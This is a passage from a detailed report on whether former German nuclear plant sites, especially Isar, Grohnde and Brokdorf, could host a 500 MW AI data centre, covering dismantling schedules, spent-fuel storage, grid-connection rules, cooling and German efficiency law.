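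The record at Würgassen makes the 2040 target look ambitious. If Isar 2 took as long as Würgassen did from shutdown to the clearance of its controlled-area buildings, it would reach that point in 2053. Stade has taken 23 years so far, and at the end of 2025 its reactor building had still not been cleared for demolition. Yet PreussenElektra wants to finish dismantling Brokdorf, which had more than twice the output of Würgassen or Stade, within 19 years of shutdown.

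Dismantling may go faster now than it did at Würgassen, one of the first large plants that Germany dismantled, where it took 17 years from the first licence to the end of nuclear dismantling. Unterweser received its first licence in February 2018, and by the end of 2025 workers had removed the reactor vessel and biological shield and prepared the four steam generators for transport. PreussenElektra has ordered similar work at several plants, so crews can repeat what they have learned. But cleaning and measuring the buildings remains the least predictable part, as the work at Stade showed, and none of the six larger plants has completed it. One or two of them could well finish a few years after 2040.

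Parts of Isar 1 will probably stay in nuclear use until work on Isar 2 and Grafenrheinfeld is nearly done, so its land is further from being free than its own dismantling progress suggests. Since May 2025 PreussenElektra has had permission to process radioactive material from those two plants in Isar 1's facilities. Isar 1 and 2 began as separate power stations with separate operators, but their laboratories, guard centre, fire station and canteen were merged from 1998. Isar 1's last damaged fuel rod went into Isar 2's pool in 2020.

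### Competing plans at Grohnde

Grohnde, on the river Weser, has the clearest timetable. Its second and final dismantling licence, *Genehmigungsbescheid für das Kernkraftwerk Grohnde (KWG)* (2026), from Lower Saxony's environment ministry, is dated 12 May 2026. PreussenElektra plans to start cutting up the reactor vessel's internal parts in early 2027 and finish by mid-2028. It wants to complete the nuclear dismantling by the mid-2030s and the ordinary demolition by 2039. World Nuclear News reports that the site will be available for redevelopment only after the demolition.

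Other projects are already planned for the surrounding area. IWR Online's *Nuclear Power Plants in Germany* (2026), a trade article from May, lists a large battery, a solar park of about 72 MW and a new substation to handle more power flowing between northern and southern Germany. It doesn't give the battery's size or builder, or the exact location of each project.

The solar park would take up the most space. German solar parks need very roughly one hectare per megawatt, so 72 MW would cover about 70 hectares. There isn't that much room around a reactor being demolished, so most of the panels would presumably stand on nearby fields, which are also the land a data centre could use before 2039. At about 1,000 hours of full output a year, the panels would produce 72 million kilowatt-hours, 2% of what the 500 MW example would consume. PreussenElektra would probably earn much more per hectare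 from a data centre, and it could put solar panels elsewhere.

The battery is a more serious obstacle. It needs only a few hectares, but it competes with a data centre for connection capacity. The substation also takes up land, though a data centre might benefit from being next to it. PreussenElektra probably can't replace the substation with a better-paying tenant, because it serves the wider grid.

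IWR Online also claimed that the future use of Germany's former nuclear sites had "already largely been determined". Five months later PreussenElektra announced the study with Nvidia, so either the existing plans leave enough room for data centres or the company is prepared to change them. PreussenElektra has its own proposal, from early 2025, to build a battery of up to 800 MW in stages at Brokdorf.

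For Isar, the same article describes an RWE project with batteries, solar panels and a gas-fired power station, although the site belongs to a competitor. The description fits RWE's plans for Gundremmingen, also in Bavaria, so the article may have mixed up the two sites. Without confirmation from either company, it is better not to count the project as a plan for Isar.

### Interim storage at Isar

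At five of the seven sites, a data centre would stand next to stored spent nuclear fuel. At Isar, the fuel is in a hall that opened in 2007 and has room for 152 casks. The hall takes up very little land, measuring 92 metres by 38 metres, or about half a football pitch. In 2025 it also received seven casks of reprocessing waste from Sellafield in England.

The federally owned company BGZ, not PreussenElektra, has run the hall since 2019 and describes it in the 2024 brochure *Sichere Zwischenlagerung am BGZ-Standort Isar*. BGZ's part of the site lies inside the closed grounds of the power station, so anyone building on those grounds today would have to deal with the security rules of both BGZ and the plant. BGZ plans to make the hall technically and organisationally independent of the plant, with its own staff. That should help anyone who later builds nearby, because the guarded zone could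 then shrink to the area around the hall and the rest of the site could open up.

The security exists because someone might attack the casks. When it licensed Germany's storage halls, the authority examined sabotage, terrorism and the deliberate crash of a large airliner. Bredberg and colleagues report that the worst calculated dose to a person nearby was well below 100 millisieverts, the guideline now in the Atomic Energy Act. That guideline is close to the dose a person receives from natural radiation in 50 years, though it applies to an extreme case. In normal operation the limit for the public, which would include staff in a data centre next door, is 1 millisievert a year.

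Access is the everyday problem for a data centre beside a nuclear facility. People who work inside the facility need a background check, which covers criminal records and intelligence files, and guards control vehicles and visitors. A large data centre may need thousands of construction workers. Checking all of them would be slow and expensive, so the developer would want a separate entrance and a fence that keeps the building outside the guarded zone. The developer might still have to talk to the nuclear regulator about tall cranes, drones and big diesel tanks for emergency generators. These complications don't rule out a data centre, but an empty industrial estate doesn't have them.

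Nobody can say when the casks will leave, either. The storage licence for Isar runs until 2047, 40 years after the first cask arrived. Germany has no repository for highly radioactive waste and has not chosen a site for one. The federal company in charge of the search estimated in 2022 that the choice would come between 2046 and 2068, with construction to follow. Bredberg and colleagues expect that all the storage halls for spent fuel will probably need longer licences. The law allows an extension only for compelling reasons and after parliament has considered it. By the end of 2025, BGZ had not applied for one anywhere. But the casks have nowhere else to go, so a data centre that opened at Isar in 2035 and ran for 20 years would almost certainly have them next door the whole time.

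### The reactor that disappeared

Germany has already turned one nuclear site beside the Isar plant back into a green field. The Niederaichbach reactor, a 106 MW prototype, started up in December 1972 and closed in July 1974 after technical problems. The authorities approved its complete removal in June 1986, and the site was released from regulation under the Atomic Energy Act on 17 August 1995. Bredberg and colleagues call it the first nuclear plant of significant output in the world to be returned to a green field. Two concrete base slabs stayed in the ground because removing them would have required lowering the groundwater.

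So complete release is possible, both technically and legally. Niederaichbach is a much weaker guide to how long it takes at a large plant, because its reactor ran for the equivalent of only 18.3 days at full power. Isar 2 had produced 400 billion kilowatt-hours by November 2022, equivalent to more than 11,000 days at full power, and so has far more activated steel and concrete. The other two nuclear power plants that Germany has fully released, Kahl and Großwelzheim, were even smaller than Niederaichbach. The three had a combined output of 147 MW, less than a quarter of Stade's.

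## What remains of the grid connection

The grid connection is the best reason to build an AI data centre at a former nuclear plant. The lines that carried 1,400 MW away from a large reactor usually still stand, while developers around Frankfurt may wait until the mid-2030s for a big new connection. But the plant's old contract covered selling power, not buying it in bulk, and the switchgear probably belongs to the grid operator. If PreussenElektra wants 500 MW for a tenant, that will almost certainly require a new application.

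### Who owns the equipment

The generator of a large reactor produced electricity at roughly 27,000 volts. Transformers beside the turbine hall raised this to 380,000 volts (380 kV), the highest voltage in the German grid, and a short line carried the power to a switchyard. Each line into a switchyard has its own bay, a set of switches and circuit breakers that can disconnect it without disturbing the others.

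E.ON once owned both the plants and the grid around them. After a European competition case, it sold its highest-voltage grid in 2010 to TenneT, a Dutch state-owned company. All seven PreussenElektra sites lie in TenneT's transmission area. The switchyards presumably went to TenneT with the rest of the grid, which would leave PreussenElektra with the transformers beside the turbine hall and perhaps the short line to the switchyard. The exact ownership boundary may differ by site, and only the contracts or the land register could settle it.

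At Isar, TenneT has applied to build a new 380 kV line between the switchyard and the Altheim substation a few kilometres away, according to Stadt Landshut's public notice, *Bekanntmachung* (2025). The application shows that the switchyard is meant to stay in use without the reactors, though it doesn't prove that TenneT owns it.

A data centre developer would benefit from the switchyard, which will still be there after PreussenElektra demolishes the plant. The bay that the reactor used is valuable too. *Herausforderung Netzanschluss*, a December 2025 position paper by the grid operators, describes free bays as scarce for years to come, even though the operators are extending old substations and building new ones. But if TenneT owns the bay, PreussenElektra can't rent it to Nvidia or anyone else.

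### Rights to feed in and to draw power

A power station mostly feeds electricity into the grid, but it also has to draw some when the reactor is off. At a plant like Brokdorf, the right to draw power was probably close to the 70 MW that its own equipment used. Even if that right survived in full, it would cover only about a seventh of the demand in the 500 MW example. A data centre could not use the much larger right to feed 1,400 MW into the grid.

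Vier ÜNB's *Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschlüsse an das Übertragungsnetz* (2026), a guide for applicants from the four transmission operators ("Vier ÜNB"), comes close to answering whether PreussenElektra could swap a right to feed in power for a right to draw it. A customer can change the capacity of an existing connection without joining the general competition, but only if the customer stays the same, nothing has to be built, the grid can handle the change and the use of the connection doesn't change fundamentally. The guide's example of a fundamental change is a switch from feeding in to mainly drawing power. Replacing a reactor with a data centre is such a switch, so it requires a new application.

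It is less clear whether the old feed-in rights still exist, because that depends on each plant's contract. Any that remain might help someone who wants to build a battery, which feeds power into the grid as well as drawing from it.

A pending federal government bill could remove most of what is left of the connection. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026) covers customers who have left some of their agreed capacity unused for more than five years and probably won't need it again. The grid operator could, with twelve months' notice, reduce their capacity to the highest level measured in those five years. At a demolition site, that might be a few megawatts.

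Five of the eight plants closed in 2015 or earlier, so they passed the five-year mark long ago. Brokdorf and Grohnde reach it at the end of December 2026, and Isar 2 in April 2028. The operator would have to take account of expansion plans and of investments that the customer has already made or ordered, but an open-ended study is not an investment and is hardly an expansion plan. The clause doesn't mention closed power stations, so lawyers could still dispute whether it covers an old feed-in right.

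The cabinet adopted the draft on 29 July 2026, according to the industry association Bitkom (2026), and it was before parliament by September (Bundestag, *Gesetz regelt Vergabe von Netzanschlüssen neu*, 2026). The coalition parties settled their remaining dispute over the package at the end of November (Märkische Oderzeitung, *Sicherheit für Solar-Besitzer*, 2026). No final vote appears in news coverage up to early December, and the parties may have changed details of the text.

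### Why a plant that exported 1,400 MW may not be able to import 500 MW

Power lines work equally well in both directions. A 380 kV circuit is a set of three conductors that can typically carry about 2,600 amperes, which gives a capacity of:

√3 × 380 kV × 2.6 kA ≈ 1,700 MW

One circuit could therefore supply three times the 500 MW in the example. Problems usually arise further away, on lines whose load the reactor used to reduce.

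A hypothetical region uses 1,400 MW and has one reactor that produces the same amount. Two circuits of 1,700 MW each link the region to the rest of the country, and they carry almost nothing while the reactor runs. When it closes, they have to bring in 1,400 MW. A 500 MW data centre raises this to 1,900 MW. Together the circuits can carry 3,400 MW, so there seems to be plenty of spare capacity.

But grid operators have to follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. If one of the two circuits failed, the other would have to carry all 1,900 MW, which is 200 MW above its limit. It would overheat and switch off, and the region would lose its supply. The operator can therefore guarantee a new customer only:

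1,700 MW − 1,400 MW = 300 MW

The region's lines have not changed since the reactor was running, and the reactor's output is a poor guide to the 300 MW. Real nodes have more lines, and power spreads over all of them in proportions that depend on the whole network, so the operator needs a computer model to work out the spare capacity. It could be well above 500 MW at one of PreussenElektra's sites and zero at another.

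AI data centres also have unusual grid requirements. *Netzanschluss für KI*, a paper from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, describes the typical AI site above 100 MW as having two or three separate feeds. Ideally, these come from different substations, so that a fault at one doesn't stop the computers. The owner should also reserve extra capacity for cooling on hot days. Thousands of chips can start or stop work at the same moment, so the grid at the connection point has to be strong enough to keep the voltage steady. Large generators provide much of this strength while they run, but at a former nuclear plant the largest one nearby has shut down.

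### The windy north and the south

Brokdorf and Unterweser are near the North Sea coast, in a part of Germany that often has more wind power than it can use or send south. When the lines heading south are full, grid operators pay northern wind farms to produce less and power stations further south to produce more. A data centre at Brokdorf could use some of that wind power before it reached the crowded lines. On calm days it would need power from elsewhere, but the lines would have more room because they would carry less wind power.

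Bavaria, by contrast, no longer has a working reactor, and another 500 MW of demand there would add to the flow on the north–south lines during many of the hours when they are already full.

New direct-current cables should change this. SuedLink is to connect the areas around Brokdorf and Grafenrheinfeld, among other places. A TenneT map for local residents (2023) shows the 4 GW SuedOstLink ending at Isar. That capacity is considerably more than the 2.4 GW that Isar 1 and Isar 2 could produce together. A data centre next to the end of the cable could draw its power there without burdening the lines that run on into Bavaria.

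However, the cable is meant to supply much more than one customer. *Verlängerung des Süd-Ost-Links* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2021) describes the new line from Isar to Altheim as a kind of extension of SuedOstLink, because it will carry the power from the north onwards. The Isar node could be busier than it was with two reactors. It might still have room for a data centre, but only TenneT can say how much.

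Brokdorf and Unterweser look like the better places for a new load based on grid flows alone. However, they may not have a free bay, and the battery planned at Brokdorf would need part of the same capacity.

### From first come, first served to a ranking

Until 2026, Germany's transmission operators handled requests for large connections in the order they arrived. This worked while there were only a few, but then developers of large batteries began applying for connections at every promising substation, often before they knew whether they would build anything. Their requests at transmission level had reached 226 GW by the start of 2025 and exceeded 250 GW by December.

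Germany's peak electricity demand is about 75 to 80 GW, so most of these batteries could never have been built. But an early application kept its place in the queue even if the project was weak. Jahns (2026), in a presentation for the transmission operator 50Hertz, warned that speculative projects would block capacity and leave later applicants with no chance of connecting for the foreseeable future. According to the December position paper, in many places no new industrial estate, data centre or gas plant could connect within ten years unless politicians stepped in.

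In April 2026 the four operators replaced the queue with a ranking by maturity, the *Reifegradverfahren*. Applicants now submit their documents by a common deadline. Where they compete for scarce capacity, the operator awards points for evidence that the project is likely to happen:

- control of the land and progress with permits (30%)
- the technical plan, including the route of the line to the substation (30%)
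- the applicant's ability to deliver, including its finances and orders for equipment (30%)
- benefits such as sharing a connection between different technologies (10%)

Projects earn no points for their size or for applying early. A winner pays a deposit of 1,500 euros per megawatt and loses it if the project fails for a reason for which it bears the risk, such as a refused permit. The deposit for the 500 MW example would be 750,000 euros, which is small for a project that would cost billions, so keeping speculators out depends mostly on the points.

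The operators announced the results of the first round on 1 December 2026. They had received 346 applications for 156 GW and offered connections to 54 projects totalling 23 GW, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026). An earlier report, Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026), put the same applications at 147 GW. By either figure, the operators offered connections for only about 15% of the requested capacity.

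| Use | Granted before the ranking, GW | Offered in the first round, GW | Total, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 66.4 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| Data centres | 4.5 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Electrolysers and other industry | 6.2 | about 5 | about 11 |

Twelve of the 54 winners were data centres, according to the headline of *54 neue Netzanschlüsse im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026). They received an average of 467 MW each, so the 500 MW example is an ordinary size for this group.

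These results slightly weaken the case for former nuclear sites. Data centres of all kinds have now been promised 10.1 GW, about five times the 2 GW that Bitkom expects Germany's AI data centres to reach by 2030. Some of the projects will fail, and some of the promised capacity may arrive late. But a company can evidently get several hundred megawatts in Germany without building near a former reactor.

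### How a former nuclear site would score

PreussenElektra would have some advantages in the ranking. It owns most or all of the land, whereas many developers have only an option to buy or lease theirs. The line to the substation would be short and might not have to cross anyone else's property, which would make the route easier to plan and document. But the operators don't consider distance to the substation when they assess the land, so a rival five kilometres away with a good route could score just as well.

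The nuclear history could lower a project's score on other criteria. Operators judge control of the land by the weakest claim to any plot the project needs, and other people's rights over the land can also lower the score. At some sites, the minority owners or BGZ, which needs access to its storage halls, may have such rights. Permits are harder too, because a building authority might hesitate to confirm a timetable for land that is still part of a licensed nuclear plant. A field outside the plant's fence would avoid most of these problems.

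The operators assess the applicant's own credit rating, not its parent's, so a new project company couldn't rely on E.ON's rating. It could pledge its deposit in advance instead. PreussenElektra could also apply in its own name and transfer the reservation later, but TenneT would have to agree, and the new holder would need to be at least as capable technically and financially. A change of technology requires a new application, so PreussenElektra couldn't obtain a connection for a battery and then transfer it to a data centre.

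It could apply for both together. Applications get credit in the ranking when different technologies share a connection, provided each needs at least 100 MW. At a site where a battery is already planned, a joint application might therefore rank higher than two separate ones.

None of these points help if the substation has no free capacity. The operators publish maps of the substations that do, and Vier ÜNB advise that an application for any other substation will normally get no offer in the current round. If a substation has some free capacity, but less than the applicant wants, the operator can offer that amount. In the imagined region above, a request for 500 MW might lead to an offer of 300 MW. The maps can change between rounds, so a site without free capacity today may have some later.

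The deadline for the first round was 30 June 2026, almost four months before PreussenElektra and Nvidia announced their study. Unless PreussenElektra had already applied without announcing it, a data centre will have to wait for the second round, which has no date yet. Under the draft law, the operators must submit their procedure to the federal regulator by 1 January 2027, and the regulator may ask for changes. If the next round began in spring 2027 and took as long as the first, the offers would come around the end of that year. The winner would then have to build its own substation and line.

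Politicians may make it easier for data centres in general to get grid connections. The economy ministry wants to secure grid access for them and for industry by law, according to October's Clean Energy Wire report, and grid operators have called for quotas so that battery projects don't take up all the capacity. The draft law would allow the operators to reserve capacity for preferred uses. The permitted criteria include local land-use plans and the efficient sharing of a grid node, which a former power station could satisfy. They also include projects tied to one location, but an AI data centre can be built almost anywhere.

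### How long others are waiting

Frankfurt is the usual example of a full grid. It has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, which has attracted data centres to the area for years. The local utility, Mainova, expects to provide larger new connections only from the mid-2030s, according to VDE. Two grid companies, Syna and Amprion, had to withdraw connection contracts because the promised power would arrive much later than agreed. For a data centre planned in Maintal, just east of the city, the possible connection date was 2037.

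If a site at Brokdorf or Grohnde could have 500 MW by 2031, it would be six years ahead of Maintal. But Maintal is in one of the most congested parts of the country, so this comparison overstates the nuclear sites' advantage. It would be fairer to compare them with the best site a developer could otherwise find, perhaps that of one of the twelve data centres that have just received offers.

Being near large power lines doesn't guarantee a timely grid connection. The coal district west of Cologne has some of the largest power stations in Europe, yet businesses there wait up to 15 years for a connection, according to Jendrischik (2026) in *Rheinisches Revier*. Such businesses usually need power from the regional grid, which a 380 kV line can't supply without transformers and local lines. According to the federal government's draft, expanding regional grids commonly takes eight to twelve years.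 A 500 MW data centre could avoid that problem by connecting at 380 kV, if the node has spare capacity.

Some data centre operators have stopped relying on the queue for grid connections and are planning their own gas-fired power stations, according to Clean Energy Wire's December report. They could build these on almost any plot with a gas pipeline, which would remove much of the reason for choosing a former nuclear site.

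### Engrida in Philippsburg

The best evidence about who gets the grid capacity at a closed plant comes from Philippsburg, on the Rhine, where the energy company EnBW is dismantling two reactors. In June 2026 a private construction firm, the Wirth Group, announced a 707 MW data centre called Engrida in the town's industrial park. It is to use the former nuclear plant's 380 kV connection, according to Data Center Map's *Engrida Data Center*.

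Baxtel's *Wirth Group* adds that the project has secured the 707 MW from TransnetBW, the local transmission operator, and has preliminary approval from the municipality. The site covers 26 hectares. Wirth plans to open it in 2029 and expand it until 2035.

Both sources are commercial directories, which tend to repeat what developers tell them, and neither quotes TransnetBW. The claim is still plausible. If Wirth had its connection by June, it must have obtained it under the old rules, because the first offers under the ranking came in December. Promises made under the old rules remain valid. Engrida would then account for about 16% of the 4.5 GW that data centres had obtained before the change, which is a large but possible share for one project.

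Wirth's funding is less certain than its grid connection. The company specialises in hygienic buildings for the food industry and is still looking for a major investor, preferably a German or European one. PreussenElektra has a famous technology partner but no reported grid connection.

EnBW owned the plant and holds a majority of TransnetBW, but this evidently didn't keep the capacity within the group. The law requires a grid operator to treat applicants alike, whoever its shareholders are. E.ON, which owns no stake in TenneT, should not expect preferential treatment from it.

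EnBW is building a battery at the Philippsburg grid node that can deliver 400 MW for two hours, according to a company press release, and TransnetBW has built a large direct-current converter next to the old plant. According to Netzentwicklungsplan Strom's *TNG-P426 Leistungsflusssteuerung Philippsburg (Ad-hoc-Maßnahme)* (2026), TransnetBW also plans to install special transformers in the Philippsburg switchyard by 2030. These would shift power from heavily loaded lines to less loaded ones, and the need for them suggests that the grid around Philippsburg has limited spare capacity.

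If the directories are right, the grid capacity at a former nuclear plant goes to whoever applies successfully, and a neighbour can take it before the plant's owner decides whether to use it. PreussenElektra would keep its advantage in land and a short line, but if its study is slow, large projects that connect nearby in the meantime could leave less capacity for its own site.

Isar may be the next case, because a data centre is planned in Niederaichbach, the municipality beside the plant. Whether it would rely on the Isar node is unclear. TenneT's map shows two places nearby where a very large customer could connect, the Isar switchyard and the Altheim substation, and a project of several hundred megawatts would probably need one of them. If it used Isar, it would compete directly with a data centre on PreussenElektra's land. Even at Altheim, it would draw on some of the same lines.

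A smaller centre could instead use the regional 110 kV grid of Bayernwerk Netz, which has its own procedure for choosing applicants by set criteria. Bayernwerk belongs to E.ON, but rules separating grids from other business forbid it to favour a sister company such as PreussenElektra.

### Connections that allow cuts

Grids are full only some of the time. In the imagined region with 300 MW to spare, the limit applies when other users draw 1,400 MW, perhaps on a winter evening. At night, when they draw 1,000 MW, the data centre could draw its full 500 MW and the total would still be below the 1,700 MW that one circuit can carry.

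Under a flexible connection agreement, the customer lets the grid operator limit its power at certain times and in return gets connected before the operator has built new lines. The draft law would let transmission operators insist on such an agreement where they can prove that capacity is short and the regulator has approved the limits. A customer could refuse if it paid to remove the bottleneck, which might be very expensive if that required a new 380 kV line.

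A cut in grid power doesn't have to stop the computers, even though VDE puts the required availability of data centres at 99.999% or more, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Batteries or generators on the site can fill the gap, and some of the work can wait. Training a new AI model can slow down for a few hours without much harm, whereas people using a chatbot would notice a slowdown at once.

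Nvidia has backed a test of the second approach. In May 2025 the American start-up Emerald AI, in which Nvidia has invested, ran its software on 256 Nvidia chips at a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. When demand on the local grid was high, the software cut the chips' power use by 25% for three hours. It slowed or paused jobs whose users had agreed to tolerate delay, while urgent jobs ran as normal.

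In the imagined region, a similar cut of 25% would be just enough if the data centre were drawing its average of 400 MW, since that would bring it down to the 300 MW that the operator can guarantee. At the full 500 MW, it would have to cut its draw from the grid by 40%, so it would need a battery. One like EnBW's in Philippsburg, which stores 800 megawatt-hours, could supply 100 MW for eight hours.

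The lost computing might be modest. If the operator required the data centre to cut its load by 100 MW for 200 hours a year, the centre would use 20,000 MWh less, or about 0.6% of its yearly consumption. An investor would want the contract to cap those hours, because the chips cost the same whether they run or not.

The Phoenix trial is encouraging but very small. Its 256 chips used well under 1 MW, less than a five-hundredth of the example's load. The mix of jobs also matters, since a data centre that mainly serves users in real time has much less work to postpone. Three hours is short compared with a cold, windless week, when German grid operators could ask for cuts on several evenings in a row. In 2025, Nvidia and Emerald AI announced a 96 MW data centre in Virginia that is designed to adjust its power use in this way, and it would be a far better guide.

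Flexibility could make a nuclear site with 300 MW of firm capacity suitable for a 500 MW data centre. It could do the same for sites that never had a reactor, so PreussenElektra would also face more competing sites.

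## Land, cooling and data lines

Besides electricity, an AI data centre needs land, cooling and fast data lines. A former nuclear plant can probably offer all of these, but so can many other places. Press reports in October listed the old cooling equipment among the main attractions, but it may be of very little use because Nvidia's newest systems hardly need river water.

### Nvidia's current racks

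Nvidia sells its AI chips in racks, steel cabinets a little taller than a person. The current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the AI work. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a building plan from the server maker Supermicro, allows for 227 kW of cooling per rack, equal to the heat of more than 110 boiling kettles. According to the data centre company Cyfuture AI, a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell, draws about 120 to 130 kW, and one from the generation before that draws about 40 kW.

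Fans can't move that much heat out of a cabinet. The new racks therefore have none and rely entirely on liquid, as Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains. A mixture of three parts water and one part propylene glycol, a kind of antifreeze, flows through metal plates that sit on the chips. The mixture can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The air outside is nearly always colder than 45°C, so it can take the heat without refrigeration.

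### How much land 500 MW would need

Supermicro fits 16 of these racks, with 1,152 GPUs, into a 5 MW unit. The 500 MW example would consist of 100 such units, or 1,600 racks and about 115,000 GPUs. This is half the number that Hofer's ratio gave. Most of the gap may come from how GPUs are counted, because each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia has sometimes counted as separate GPUs.

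The GPU racks use about 3.6 of the 5 MW. Network equipment, storage and cooling need the rest. If there are as many other racks as GPU racks, and each takes up 3 square metres including its share of the aisles, the computing halls cover:

3,200 racks × 3 m² = 9,600 m²

That is about one hectare, or less than one and a half football pitches. The equipment that powers and cools the chips takes up far more room. The estimates below are rough, and an engineer could reasonably arrive at quite different ones.

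| Part of the site | Assumption | Hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | 3,200 racks | 1 |
| Power rooms, pumps and offices | Twice the area of the halls | 2 |
| Outdoor coolers | 500 units of 1 MW, 80 m² each with space for air | 4 |
| Emergency generators | 170 units of 3 MW, 100 m² each | 1.7 |
| Substation | One connection at 380 kV | 3 |

The total is about 12 hectares. Roads, fences, rainwater basins and safety distances might add half as much again, for about 18 hectares.

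The retail group Schwarz is building a data centre with an initial connected load of 200 MW on 13 hectares at Lübbenau, a former coal plant site in Brandenburg, according to Schwarz Digits' *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025). At that ratio, 500 MW would need 32.5 hectares. This probably overstates the need, because the Lübbenau centre will also run ordinary cloud services, whose servers use less power per square metre, and because the group can expand it later. At the density planned for Engrida in Philippsburg, 500 MW would need 18 hectares.

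A plot of 20 to 30 hectares looks sensible. Large nuclear plant sites typically cover a few dozen hectares, which is enough once demolition is finished. Before then, a developer could save space by stacking the data halls on two or three floors and putting coolers on the roof.

### Why the servers would not move into the old buildings

The reactor building would make a very poor shell for a data centre. At a plant like Isar 2, its concrete walls are nearly 2 metres thick and enclose a steel sphere 56 metres across. An empty floor across the sphere's widest part would measure only about 2,500 square metres, a quarter of what the computing halls need. The thick walls would make every new pipe and cable harder to install. The reactor building is also the last part of the plant to receive clearance.

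A turbine hall looks more promising because it is long and high and has a crane. But the turbine and generator stood on a concrete table several storeys high in the middle of the hall. A developer would have to break out the table and put in new floors strong enough for racks that weigh well over a tonne each. Each floor would still provide only about half a hectare. Dismantling crews often want the hall too, for cutting up and sorting material.

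New halls are simpler, and the builder can lay out the pipes, cables and fire compartments to suit the racks. Schwarz chose new halls at Lübbenau and first cleared the old power plant, which involved more than 20,000 cubic metres of concrete and stone. PreussenElektra's offices, workshops and canteens might survive and would be useful to a construction team.

### Getting rid of the heat

A reactor produces heat and turns part of it into electricity. Isar 2 had a thermal output of 3,950 MW and a gross electrical output of 1,485 MW, the figure that atw also gives. The rest had to go into the surroundings:

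3,950 MW − 1,485 MW = 2,465 MW

These ratings imply an efficiency of 37.6%, which is high for a reactor but believable for one of the last that Germany built. A data centre turns practically all its electricity into heat, so the 500 MW example would shed 500 MW of heat at full load, a fifth as much as Isar 2 did. At its average load of 400 MW, it would shed about a sixth as much.

One way to shed that heat is to pump river water through a heat exchanger and return it warmer. A cubic metre of water absorbs 4.19 megajoules for each degree that it warms. If the water may warm by 10 degrees, the example needs:

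500 MW ÷ (4.19 MJ/m³ per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 12 m³ per second

Cooling Isar 2 directly from the river would have required 59 cubic metres of water per second, a large part of the Isar's flow in a dry summer, so the plant had a cooling tower. Brokdorf, Stade and Unterweser stand on the tidal Elbe and Weser and took their cooling water directly from those rivers.

A cooling tower needs much less water because evaporating some of it removes a great deal of heat. Nvidia says a conventional data centre with cooling towers uses 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt a year, or about 9,800 cubic metres. At that rate, 500 MW would require 4.9 million cubic metres a year, roughly what 100,000 people in Germany use at home.

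The alternative is a dry cooler, a large outdoor radiator with fans that works like the one in a car. The water stays in a closed loop. Ali Heydari, who directs data centre cooling at Nvidia, says the company's reference design consumes no water except during "maybe 1% of the year" (about 88 hours), when some climates may require chillers.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this claim, but the physics supports it for Germany. Even on a 35°C afternoon, the air is 10 degrees cooler than the maximum allowed coolant temperature, although a heat exchanger between the chips and the outdoor loop reduces this margin by a few degrees. Supermicro's plan for the same racks, however, includes cooling towers, which usually evaporate water and take up less land than dry coolers. An operator who also housed older, air-cooled servers would need colder water too.

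### What the old intakes, towers and permits are worth

A data centre that uses dry coolers gains little from the river. River water would save some of the electricity used by fans and might replace the chillers on the hottest days, but rivers are also warm on those days, and water permits usually limit how warm the river may become from a discharge.

The old cooling equipment is also poorly suited to a data centre. The large pumps and pipes handled several times the flow that the example would need. The condensers, in which river water cooled the steam, sit under the turbine and will be scrapped with it. A natural-draught cooling tower, the tall concrete kind, could easily handle 500 MW. However, it would evaporate some of the water to make the rest colder than Nvidia's racks require, and someone would have to maintain a huge structure for a fifth of its intended load. PreussenElektra has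 already blown up both towers at Grafenrheinfeld. The intake structures on the riverbank are the most useful remnant, since building in a river is slow and disturbs protected habitats.

An old water permit would also be of little use to a developer. Under Germany's Water Resources Act, a permit covers a particular purpose and a set amount of water. It can pass to a new owner together with the intake, but cooling a data centre is a different purpose from cooling a reactor, so the water authority would almost certainly require a new application. The authority can also revoke an ordinary permit, and it can cancel even the stronger form of water right without compensation after three years without use. Plants that still need water during dismantling may have kept a right to small amounts. A developer who wanted 12 cubic metres per second would have to apply from scratch, though the authority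 would already have decades of measurements of how warm discharges affected that stretch of river.

### The rules on efficiency and waste heat

The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 limits how much electricity a data centre may use for anything except computing. It requires new data centres to have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of no more than 1.2. PUE is the yearly electricity consumption of the whole data centre divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment in the 500 MW example could draw 417 MW. At 1.1, it could draw 455 MW from the same grid connection, so operators have their own reasons to cool efficiently. Google reports a PUE of 1.09 and Microsoft 1.12, according to *Abwärme Rechenzentren* (Jendrischik, 2026).

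The Act also requires new data centres to reuse part of their energy as heat. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), a bill the cabinet adopted in June, would loosen some of these rules. For a data centre that opens after July 2028, as any on PreussenElektra's land would, the two versions compare as follows.

| Rule | Act of 2023 | Bill of 2026 |
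|---|---|---|
| PUE | At most 1.2, within two years of opening | At most 1.2, within four years |
| Reused energy | At least 20% | At least 20%, but no minimum where a heat network connection is not reasonable |
| Heating the operator's own offices | Does not count as reuse | Counts |
| Renewable electricity | 100% from 2027 | 50% now, 100% from 2030 |

Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and the industry clashed over the bill before a committee hearing in October. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Burtscher (2026) expected the Bundestag to pass it in November. The 2023 rules apply until the changes take effect.

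Those rules are hard to meet in the countryside. The 500 MW example uses 3.5 TWh a year, so the operator would have to supply 20% of that, or 700 million kilowatt-hours, as heat. A German home needs very roughly 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year for heating and hot water, so this would heat about 47,000 homes. Heating every home in Brokdorf, a village of around 1,000 people, would meet about 1% of the requirement. Landshut, a city of about 75,000 people some 15 kilometres from the Isar plant, could take much more, but even all its homes together would not use enough. Heated greenhouses need perhaps 4 million kilowatt-hours per hectare a year, so the operator would need about 175 hectares of them.

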